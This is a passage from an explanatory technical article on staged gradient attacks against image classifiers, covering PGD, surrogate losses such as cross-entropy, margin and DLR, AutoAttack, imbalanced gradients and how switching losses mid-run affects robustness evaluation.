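# Staged gradient attacks: changing the loss function during an adversarial attack on a classifier

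## What problem does a gradient attack solve?

A gradient attack searches for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a trained model misclassifies even though they differ from ordinary inputs by too little to matter to a person. Researchers mostly attack image classifiers, usually to measure their robustness. One group trains a model that is meant to resist small changes, another group attacks it, and the share of images the model still classifies correctly is the estimate of its robustness. The attacks are usually white-box, which means the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute how its output responds to every pixel. Staged gradient attacks switch from one objective to another partway through a run.

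### The classifier and the allowed inputs

An image classifier takes an image $x$, which is a list of $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a raw score for each of $K$ classes. The score $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and the class with the largest logit is the model's answer. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

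Let $y$ be the true class. The attacker may replace $x$ by any image $x'$ in an allowed set around it:

$$S(x) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^d : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value can change by at most eight levels. Other norms allow different sets of changes. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, for instance, the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels as long as its Euclidean length stays within the budget.

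The attack succeeds if some class other than $y$ has the largest logit at $x'$, so the natural function to maximise is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 when the model errs and 0 otherwise. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) gives this loss's discontinuity at the boundary between classes as the reason attackers replace it. Suppose the true class has logit 5 and its nearest rival 3. Changing the image so that the logits become 4.9 and 3.1 is progress, but the 0-1 loss stays at 0 and its slope is zero, so the attacker can't tell from it that the change helped. The attacker instead maximises a smoother surrogate loss $L$, hoping that the model errs where $L$ is high.

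### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to climb a surrogate loss is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

(The attack raises the loss; it is called "descent" because it minimizes the negative of the loss.) The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the step size $\alpha$. This suits the $\ell_\infty$ budget, which limits each pixel value separately, so changing one value less does not allow another to change more. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the allowed set back to the nearest permitted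 one.

Here is one step of an attack on three pixel values, using invented gradients. The values are in units of 1/255, the budget is 8/255, and the step size is 2/255. The testing framework in *Auto-ART* (2026) uses the same budget and step size by default, with 100 iterations.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 30 | 250 |
| Allowed range | 92 to 108 | 22 to 38 | 242 to 255 |
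| Value before the step | 107 | 26 | 254 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.003 | −0.8 | +0.05 |
| After the sign step | 109 | 24 | 256 |
| After projection | 108 | 24 | 255 |

Pixel A has reached the limit set by the budget, and pixel C has reached the top of the brightness scale. Pixel B has reached neither limit. The sign step moves A and B by the same amount, although the gradient at A is more than 250 times smaller.

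PGD stops making progress near a local maximum, a point from which every small allowed move lowers the loss. To avoid settling for a poor maximum, attackers use restarts, running the attack again from new random points in the allowed set and keeping the best result. Mądry and colleagues tested how much restarts matter by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The end points were far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. The team conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD. However, their histograms show cross-entropy values, which give little evidence about where an attack that maximizes another loss would end.

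### Three surrogate losses

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is also the oldest choice for attacking them:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log P_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

It rises as the true class loses probability. With more than two classes, no single value of it separates right answers from wrong ones. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point to another weakness in its gradient:

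$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1 - P_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} P_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is almost certain of the true class, $1 - P_y$ and all the other $P_i$ are close to zero, and so is the gradient. Computer arithmetic can then round the gradient to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow.

The margin loss, which many papers call the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, compares two logits directly:

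$$\mathrm{Margin} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

It is positive exactly when the model errs. Its size still depends on the scale of the logits, though, and the scale is arbitrary: multiplying every logit by the same positive constant changes none of the model's answers. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

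Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the largest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third largest, so the loss needs at least three classes. The numerator is the margin again. Dividing by a gap between logits cancels the scale, and for a correctly classified image the result always lies between −1 and 0. Take four classes with logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, of which the first is the true one, and then multiply all four by ten:

| Loss | Logits 5, 3, 1, 0 | Logits 50, 30, 10, 0 |
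|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.149 | about 0.000000002 |
| Margin | −2 | −20 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All these are untargeted losses: they reward a fall of the true class relative to the others, whichever class takes its place. A targeted attack picks a wrong class $t$ and pushes the image towards it, for example by maximising $z_t - z_y$. In robustness testing the target is only a guide. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, count any misclassification that a targeted run happens to produce. The targeted form of DLR needs a different denominator:

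$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

With the old denominator, if the classifier ranked the correct class $y$ first and the target third, the fraction would equal 1 regardless of the pixel values, so the loss would have zero gradient.

### Choosing the step size

With a large step size, an attack crosses the allowed set quickly but overshoots near a maximum. A small step size avoids overshooting, but the attack may converge to a poor local maximum. Early attacks used a fixed step size, such as $\varepsilon/4$. Antoniou and colleagues list several schedules that replaced it, including one that divides the step size by ten at each of two preset points and one that decreases it smoothly from $2\varepsilon$ to zero along a cosine curve.

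Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced together with DLR, adjusts the step size according to the progress of the run. The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$ and can change only at fixed checkpoints, which for a run of 100 steps fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved there. After halving, the run resumes from the best point found so far. Each update also includes a quarter of the previous movement as momentum.

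Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. With cross-entropy, the strongest fixed-step version left an average of 54.84% of images correctly classified, while Auto-PGD left 54.00%. Auto-PGD with DLR left 48.53%. On these models, the better step-size rule lowered accuracy by about one point, and changing the loss lowered it by more than five.

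### Why a weak attack flatters the model

Those percentages are robust accuracies. A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly at every point of the allowed set. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. An attack gives an upper bound instead, because it counts an image as robust whenever it finds no misclassified point, even though it may have missed one. A stronger attack misses fewer of these points, which lowers the bound towards the true robust accuracy.

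The errors can be large. One defence in Croce and Hein's collection had 89.48% robust accuracy against Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and 0.00% against Auto-PGD on targeted DLR, with the same model and budget. They tested 49 deterministic models, and their combined attack found lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one, by more than ten points in 13 cases.

Some papers report the error rate under attack, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, and some of those call it the attack success rate. That name is slightly misleading because the figure includes images that the model misclassified before the attack. In Croce and Hein's test, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Its error rate under attack is 55.96%, but 12.86 points of that come from images it misclassified without an attack. The attack made the model misclassify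 just under half of the images it had originally classified correctly.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's combined attack, AutoAttack, has become the common yardstick. It bundles four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them for each new defence:

- Auto-PGD on untargeted cross-entropy, one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on targeted DLR, 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
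- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), also against nine targets, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of climbing a loss inside a fixed budget.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that reads the model's scores but never its gradients, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The attacks run in sequence to save time, each only on the images that the earlier ones did not break. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still lists the same four components.

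RobustBench is the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack. It accepts only models that have usable gradients, give the same output every time for the same input and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying, because defences that break these rules often block standard attacks without making the model more robust. RobustBench flags a model when Square Attack lowers its robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result, since an attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat attacks that do. The model that prompted this rule had a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% after the team ran Square Attack with 30 restarts. For such cases, the leaderboard also accepts attacks tailored to a particular model and shows the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained.

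*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 186 robust models across four of the leaderboard's tracks, including 98 in the CIFAR-10 track at 8/255. The most robust of those 98, MeanSparse, has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. A copy of the project's own model list on ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page gives MeanSparse 73.10% and ranks it second. The list probably shows the lowest accuracy known from any attack instead of the AutoAttack result. It does so for three older entries, for which Croce and colleagues printed both figures. If so, another attack reduced MeanSparse's accuracy by about two points more than AutoAttack did.

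Scionis and colleagues object more generally to using AutoAttack as the standard. It cannot measure how far its result is from the worst case, and a ranking at one budget can change at another. Their own combinations of attacks match or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defences under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, on an index that averages over budgets. A result reported as AutoAttack also may not come from the full procedure. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB as ineffective on its models and tests only a quarter of the images, and its figures are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

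### Stages and restarts

A stage is a run of consecutive steps on one loss and one constraint. A staged attack has at least two stages in a planned order, and each begins at the point where the previous one ended. The PGD formula hardly changes:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S_{s(t)}}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{s(t)}(x^t, y))\big)$$

The index $s(t)$ says which stage is in force at step $t$. If it never changes, this is a single-loss attack.

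Neither Auto-PGD nor AutoAttack is staged in this sense. Croce and Hein describe an exploration phase and an exploitation phase in Auto-PGD, but the two differ only in step size, not in loss or budget. AutoAttack changes its objective from one component to the next, but each component starts again from the original image rather than from the point where the previous one stopped.

A restart discards the current point, draws a new one, and runs the whole schedule again from the first step. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) designed a two-stage attack for models in which one term of the loss dominates the other. Their formula has separate counters for steps and restarts. The loss changes when the step counter passes a set value, but the attack continues from the current perturbed image. When the restart counter goes up, the attack begins again from a new random perturbation.

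Changing the loss after step 50 of a 100-step run adds no steps, while restarting for a second 100-step run doubles the number of steps. However, changing the loss can make the result worse, because the original loss might have needed the remaining steps. A restart avoids this risk because the attacker keeps the better of the two runs.

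## Why does maximising one loss end at the wrong point?

A single-loss attack can end at an image that the model still classifies correctly even though a misclassified one lies within the budget. The loss may have its maximum at a correctly classified image, so that even a perfect search would end there. Alternatively, the search may stop before it reaches a good maximum. Papers often report both problems as overestimated robustness, but the remedies differ. A better optimiser can fix a failed search, but if the maximum is at the wrong point, it will only reach that point sooner.

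If one attack fails on an image but a different attack finds an adversarial example for it, we can tell the two causes apart by comparing the loss at the failed attack's final point with the loss at the adversarial example. If the failed attack ended at a higher loss, the loss ranks the two points wrongly. If it ended at a lower loss, the search missed a point with higher loss.

### A maximum in the wrong place

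Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give the scores of two perturbed versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within a budget of 8/255:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Probability of the other eight classes together | 49.51% | 7.81% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
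| Margin | −0.402 | +0.503 |
| Model's answer | right | wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers the first version, even though it does not fool the model, because cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, which is lower in that version. The remaining probability is spread over nine other classes, so none of them overtakes the true class. Liu and colleagues call such inputs "high-loss non-adversarial examples".

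Cross-entropy determines whether the model is right only when it is low enough or high enough. If the true class has more than half the probability, no other class can have more, so the model is right whenever the cross-entropy is below $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. With $K$ classes, if the true class has a probability below $1/K$, some other class must have more, so the model is wrong whenever the cross-entropy exceeds $\log K$, which is about 2.303 for ten classes. Between these values the model may be right or wrong, and both of Liu and colleagues' images fall in that range. The range widens with the number of classes, and its upper end is about 6.9 for 1,000 classes.

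Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example in which maximising cross-entropy fails even when the search finds the exact maximum. Their classifier has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three classes with logits $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. At the starting point $(0, -1)$ the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is the true one. The attacker may move the point by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy reaches its maximum, about 0.970, when the attacker raises $x_2$ by the full 0.8. The logits are then 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still correct. Raising both inputs by about 0.57 gives logits of about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier picks the third class, but the cross-entropy there is only 0.920.

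The margin loss cannot have this fault. Robey and colleagues prove that if the allowed set contains an adversarial example, the point with the highest margin in that set has a positive margin and is misclassified. DLR always has the same sign as the margin, so the point that maximises it is also misclassified. If an attack on either loss misses an existing adversarial example, its search has failed to reach the maximum.

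Liu and colleagues tested how often maximising cross-entropy leads PGD to the wrong point. They trained several networks on adversarial examples made by PGD, which is called adversarial training, and attacked them with PGD and other methods. These included the Carlini-Wagner attack, which combines the margin loss with a penalty on the size of the change. On ResNet-18, PGD failed on 190 images where the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded, and the mean cross-entropy was 0.105 higher at PGD's end points than at the Carlini-Wagner attack's. The results were similar for GoogLeNet (192 images, 0.097 higher) and VGG-19 (202 images, 0.111 higher). The team puts the overall incidence at 1.5% to 3%. The differences are averages, so PGD may not have reached a higher loss on all 190 ResNet-18 images, and some of those may be search failures.

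PGD also broke some images that the Carlini-Wagner attack missed. On ResNet-34, a larger network, 1.57% of the images were broken only by the Carlini-Wagner attack and 1.84% only by PGD. On adversarially trained models like these, the misplaced maximum lowers PGD's success rate by a couple of percentage points, and switching to the Carlini-Wagner attack gains those images but loses about as many others.

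### Why the gradient vanishes when the model is confident

Even where cross-entropy ranks the points correctly, the attacker needs a usable slope to climb. Because the wrong classes' probabilities add up to $1 - P_y$, Croce and Hein's formula for the gradient is equivalent to

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \ne y} P_i \,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y)$$

Its length is therefore at most $(1 - P_y)$ times the length of the longest difference in brackets. If the true class's logit leads every other logit by at least $g$, then $1 - P_y$ is at most $(K-1)e^{-g}$. For ten classes and a lead of 20, this bound is about 0.00000002.

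A small gradient harms PGD only because of rounding, since the sign step ignores the gradient's size. In the usual single-precision arithmetic, a lead of 20 already makes $P_y$ round to exactly 1, so the weight $1 - P_y$ on the true class's logit becomes zero. When the lead exceeds roughly 100, the wrong classes' probabilities also round to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also lists floating-point errors among the causes of overestimated robustness, and researchers have designed losses to reduce these errors.

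Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They divided all the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy. This division doesn't change the model's predictions. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

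However, rescaling the logits also affects where the loss has its maximum. If an attacker multiplies the logits by a large constant, cross-entropy divided by that constant approaches the margin, or zero where the margin is negative. Multiplying the scores of Liu and colleagues' two images by ten changes their cross-entropies from 1.196 and 1.057 to 0.018 and 5.04, so the misclassified image now has the higher loss. If the attacker instead divides the logits by a large constant, maximising cross-entropy is nearly the same as pushing the true logit below the average of all the logits. That average matters little to the attacker, who needs only one wrong class to score higher than the true one. Small logits therefore preserve the gradient but make a misplaced maximum more likely, while large logits do the reverse.

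### Imbalanced gradients

The margin loss has its maximum in the right place, and its gradient does not shrink as the model grows confident. The search can still fail. The gradient is a sum of two terms:

$$\nabla_x (z_{\max} - z_y) = \nabla_x z_{\max} + \nabla_x (-z_y)$$

Here $z_{\max}$ is the largest wrong-class logit. Following the first term raises that logit, and following the second lowers the true class's logit. Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one term dominates the other and steers the attack away from a successful direction.

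In their example, the input is a single value of 0, which the attacker may change by up to 2 in either direction. Moving left raises the wrong class's logit, while moving right lowers the true class's logit at a faster rate. PGD therefore moves right and stops at +2, where the model is still correct, although it would have erred at −2. The gradient at 0 correctly gives the direction in which the margin rises fastest locally, but the margin does not rise enough in that direction to cause an error.

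To measure imbalance in a real network, Ma and colleagues look at the input values for which the two terms have opposite signs. Let $D_1$ be the set of those values where $\nabla_x z_{\max}$ is the larger in magnitude, and $D_2$ the set where $\nabla_x(-z_y)$ is. The Gradient Imbalance Ratio, or GIR, is

$$r_j = \sum_{i \in D_j} \left| \frac{\partial (z_{\max} - z_y)}{\partial x_i} \right|, \qquad \mathrm{GIR} = \max\left\{ \frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1} \right\}$$

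Here is the calculation for four pixel values with invented gradients:

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of $z_{\max}$ | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Gradient of $-z_y$ | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Sum | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Dominant term | $-z_y$ | $-z_y$ | $z_{\max}$ | none, the signs agree |

The $z_{\max}$ term dominates only pixel C, so $r_1 = 0.4$. The $-z_y$ term dominates A and B, so $r_2 = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$, and the GIR is 2. A sign step on the margin moves A and B in the direction that lowers the logit of the strongest wrong class.

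On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, several defences had a much higher average GIR than a network with standard adversarial training. Ma and colleagues then ran 20 steps of PGD on each term of the margin separately. On four defences with imbalanced gradients, maximising $z_{\max}$ alone fooled the model more often than maximising the full margin, even though $z_{\max}$ ignores the true class. On the network with standard adversarial training, the full margin worked better than either term. For one image, the team plotted the margin along the direction that lowers the true class's logit fastest. The margin was flat in that direction but rose steeply in the opposite one, so the attack could have succeeded by raising the true class's logit.

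The GIR is a poor guide to the size of the resulting error. It describes the image at which it is computed, and it can drop within a few steps of an attack. The team compared PGD with Margin Decomposition, their two-stage attack, which maximises one of the two terms before the full margin. The defence MART had a higher GIR than the defence Sense, yet PGD gave a robust accuracy only about 4 points higher than Margin Decomposition did for MART, compared with about 21 points higher for Sense.

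### The label-smoothing experiment

The three defences for which PGD gave the most inflated results all used label smoothing. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing with factor $\alpha$ moves a share $\alpha$ of the target and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, the true class's target becomes 0.55 and every other class's 0.05. Ma and colleagues suspected that equal targets for the wrong classes flatten those classes' logits as functions of the pixels, so that $\nabla_x z_{\max}$ becomes small and $\nabla_x(-z_y)$ dominates. They tested the idea by training the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with and without smoothing at $\alpha = 0.5$:

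| Training | Robust accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy under the staged attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing raised the adversarially trained network's robustness by almost six points as measured by PGD, but lowered it very slightly as measured by the staged attack. The GIR also rose when the team added smoothing, most of all in the network without adversarial training. This is good evidence that smoothing makes PGD overestimate robustness, but weaker evidence that imbalance is the reason, because the two attacks differ in more than their losses. In the team's main comparison, PGD used a fixed step size of 0.8/255, whereas each stage of the staged attack began at 16/255.

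In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) had already found that step size and starting point can matter more than the loss. They trained a network of the same architecture with $\alpha = 0.9$ and no adversarial training. Twenty steps of PGD left 74.83% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 74.10% with the margin loss. Auto-PGD, still on cross-entropy, left 6.86%, so a better search on the original loss removed most of the apparent robustness. Output Diversified Initialization (ODI), which begins each restart by pushing the logits in a random direction, left 0.15% after 20 restarts.

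Fu and colleagues explain the effect through the size of the logits. If $M_i = z_y - z_i$ is the true class's lead over class $i$, the smoothed training loss is

$$\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i \ne y} M_i + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-M_i}\Big)$$

The second term falls as the leads grow, but the first term rises, so training settles on modest leads. The logits ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing and from about −0.08 to 0.7 with $\alpha = 0.9$. Logits in the narrower range give the true class a probability of only about 20%, so vanishing gradients from overconfidence cannot explain why PGD failed here. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) also reports inflated results under PGD after adding label smoothing to adversarial training, and attributes them to gradient masking, the general term for gradients of little use to an attacker.

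### Restarts and momentum

Random restarts are the usual remedy for a search that depends on its starting point. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) describes a case where they work well. The input is a single number, and PGD tries to maximise the margin loss. Runs that start to the left of the original value end at a misclassified point, and runs that start to the right end at a correctly classified one. A single random start succeeds half the time, and at least one of two succeeds 75% of the time.

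Ma and colleagues found far worse odds of success on their four most imbalanced defences. They gave PGD 100 restarts of 400 steps, or 40,000 steps per image. They also tried momentum, which can carry an attack past a poor local maximum.

| Defence | PGD | PGD, 100 restarts of 400 steps | With momentum | Staged attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 72.48% | 70.70% | 73.25% | 45.07% |
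| Feature Scattering | 68.64% | 64.10% | 70.79% | 42.16% |
| Sense | 59.86% | 56.00% | 62.41% | 39.91% |
| Bilateral | 60.95% | 64.08% | 51.52% | 39.39% |

If each random start had even a 5% chance of succeeding on a given image, 100 starts would break that image more than 99% of the time. On Adversarial Interpolation, all 100 starts failed on about 70% of the images, while the staged attack failed on only 45%. For many images, the region from which PGD would succeed must therefore be so small that random noise within the budget seldom lands in it.

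The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The team says it ran the restart and momentum attacks on 1,000 images, but accuracy on 1,000 images is always a multiple of 0.1%, and several of these figures are not. The staged attack's figures are the same as in the main comparison. On Bilateral, 100 restarts appear to do worse than plain PGD, which suggests that the columns cover different images. Momentum made the attack slightly weaker on three defences, perhaps because it carried the search further in the wrong direction, but it lowered Bilateral's robust accuracy by more than nine points. The table therefore supports the claim that momentum can weaken an attack, but not that it always does.

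Choosing the starting points differently helps more. With five restarts of 100 steps, the same number as PGD had in the main comparison, ODI brought Adversarial Interpolation down to 50.85%, compared with 73.05% for PGD. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' result. Restarts help when they change the direction of the search, which new random noise often fails to do.

### How imbalanced gradients differ from obfuscated gradients

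Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described an earlier way defences defeat PGD. They call gradients obfuscated when a defence's design leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. The defence may contain an operation that has no derivative or is numerically unstable, randomise its output, or run so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Of nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six completely and one partially.

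With imbalanced gradients, the gradient exists and is correct, and following it raises the loss. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) therefore lists the two as separate problems that an evaluation attack must withstand.

Athalye and colleagues proposed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, and many later papers check for them. Ma and colleagues checked the four defences in the table above and found none of the signs. The results for Adversarial Interpolation, given as error rates under attack, are typical:

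| Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | One step 23.06%, PGD 27.52% |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | Black-box 10.89% and 24.80%, PGD 27.52% |
| An attack with an unlimited budget falls short of 100% | 100% |
| A larger budget does not help | Error rises from 27.52% to 100% |
| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | No success in 100,000 samples per image |

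Most of these checks look for a cruder attack that beats PGD, so they miss imbalanced gradients when those gradients also hinder the cruder attack. SPSA, the stronger of the two black-box attacks, estimates the gradient from the model's scores at slightly altered inputs. When Ma and colleagues gave SPSA their two-stage sequence of losses, the error rate it caused on Adversarial Interpolation rose from 24.80% to 40.30%, well above the rate for white-box PGD. The second warning sign would then have appeared, so the black-box check had missed the problem because of SPSA's original loss.

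Networks trained with label smoothing can pass or fail the checks for masked gradients. On Fu and colleagues' network, 20 steps of PGD left a higher robust accuracy (74.83%) than a one-step attack did (67.17%), which is the first warning sign. On Ma and colleagues' smoothed network, which had no adversarial training, PGD left 10.86% and one step left 48.09%, so the sign was absent even though PGD still overestimated robustness. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, reach the same conclusion for defences that inject random noise into the network, and argue that passing all five checks does not rule out masked gradients.

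### Similar loss does not mean equal success

These failures seem to conflict with the early finding by Mądry and colleagues that PGD reaches nearly the same cross-entropy from every random start. Two of their maxima were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed set, the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other, and the loss dipped along the line between them. PGD had therefore found many separate maxima with nearly equal loss.

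Points with the same cross-entropy may not all fool the model, because success depends on the margin. Liu and colleagues' two images differ by only 0.139 in cross-entropy, and the one with the lower value fools the model. If the runs around an image all end with a cross-entropy between 1.0 and 1.2, their histogram looks tight, but some of the end points may be adversarial and others not. Agreement between runs is also weak evidence about points that none of them reached. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist.

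Later work shows that PGD can plateau too low even when measured by cross-entropy, the loss it maximises. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven different step sizes on networks from two teams, one of them Mądry and colleagues. Auto-PGD reached a higher average cross-entropy than any of these runs, using only gradients of the same loss.

In a more indirect comparison, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026, *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*) repeated a gradient-free local search from many random seeds against undefended models, with a penalty on the size of the change. For many images, the runs ended at different perturbations with different objective values. The search stops raising the loss as soon as the model errs, so two runs can be equally successful but end at different losses.

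Mądry and colleagues' conjecture has held up fairly well for the kind of network they studied. In Ma and colleagues' main comparison, a network with standard adversarial training had 45.32% robust accuracy under PGD, and the staged attack lowered that by only 0.62 points. The difference was 28 points for a network trained with Adversarial Interpolation.

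## Why can changing the loss partway help?

An attack can get stuck at a point where no small step within the budget increases the loss. A different loss can usually still be increased from that point, so switching losses lets the attack continue from there. This helps only if the new steps lead towards a misclassified image, so the last stage should use a loss such as the margin or DLR, whose maximum within the budget is at a misclassified point whenever one exists.

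### Stuck for one loss, free for another

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD with sign steps comes to rest only if every pixel value meets one of these conditions:

- The value is at its upper limit and the gradient there is positive or zero.
- The value is at its lower limit and the gradient there is negative or zero.
- The value is between its limits and the gradient there is exactly zero.

After a switch, the image stays unchanged only if the new loss also meets these conditions at every pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If all of them are at a limit and the two losses' gradients agree in sign at 99% of them, about 31 values still move on the first step after the switch. With a fixed step size, PGD often bounces back and forth across a ridge instead of settling. Switching can stop this too, because the new loss may not have a ridge in the same place.

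Switching the loss succeeds in the three-class example from Robey and colleagues. Maximising cross-entropy took the attack from $(0, -1)$ to $(0, -0.2)$, where the classifier was still correct. The margin is $|x_1| + x_2$, which rises when $x_1$ moves away from zero in either direction. After the switch, two margin steps of length 0.4, each followed by projection back into the budget, reach a misclassified point. Using the margin from the start would also have succeeded, so the switch here only corrects a poor initial choice of loss.

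Antoniou and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between consecutive PGD points on three robust classifiers, averaged over 100 images. With a single loss, the distance became small as the run went on, while in the staged runs it rose suddenly at the switch. They take this as a sign that changing the loss makes the search more diverse. However, switching to any loss with different gradient signs would produce a jump, even if that loss were useless for the attack.

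The paper's illustration uses a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, and a Euclidean budget of 0.4. The paper reports that PGD on the margin gets stuck at one point, while a run that changes its loss halfway finds an adversarial example. With the printed numbers, the margin attack does get stuck. It moves straight to the edge of the budget and stays there with a margin of about −0.24. Switching to cross-entropy at that point would move the attack along the edge, but no attack can succeed within 0.4 because the nearest misclassified point is about 0.50 from the start. The published plot presumably used slightly different numbers.

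A badly chosen last stage can even undo a successful attack. Of the two perturbed images from Liu and colleagues, the correctly classified one has the higher cross-entropy, so a final stage that maximizes cross-entropy could move from the misclassified image to the correctly classified one. An attacker can keep the successful result by saving any misclassified image as soon as the run reaches it, but the remaining steps are still wasted.

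### When a switch changes nothing

Multiplying a gradient by a positive number does not change any of its signs. If the gradient of one loss is a positive multiple of the other's at every point, sign steps on the two losses are identical and the switch has no effect. Cross-entropy and minus the true-class probability are such a pair:

$$\nabla_x(-\log P_y) = \frac{1}{P_y}\,\nabla_x(-P_y)$$

The two losses also rise and fall together, so Auto-PGD would adjust its step size the same way with either, and the two runs could differ only because of rounding.

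With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin are another such pair. If $m$ is the margin, then

$$\mathrm{CE} = \log(1 + e^{m}), \qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (1 - P_y)\,\nabla_x m$$

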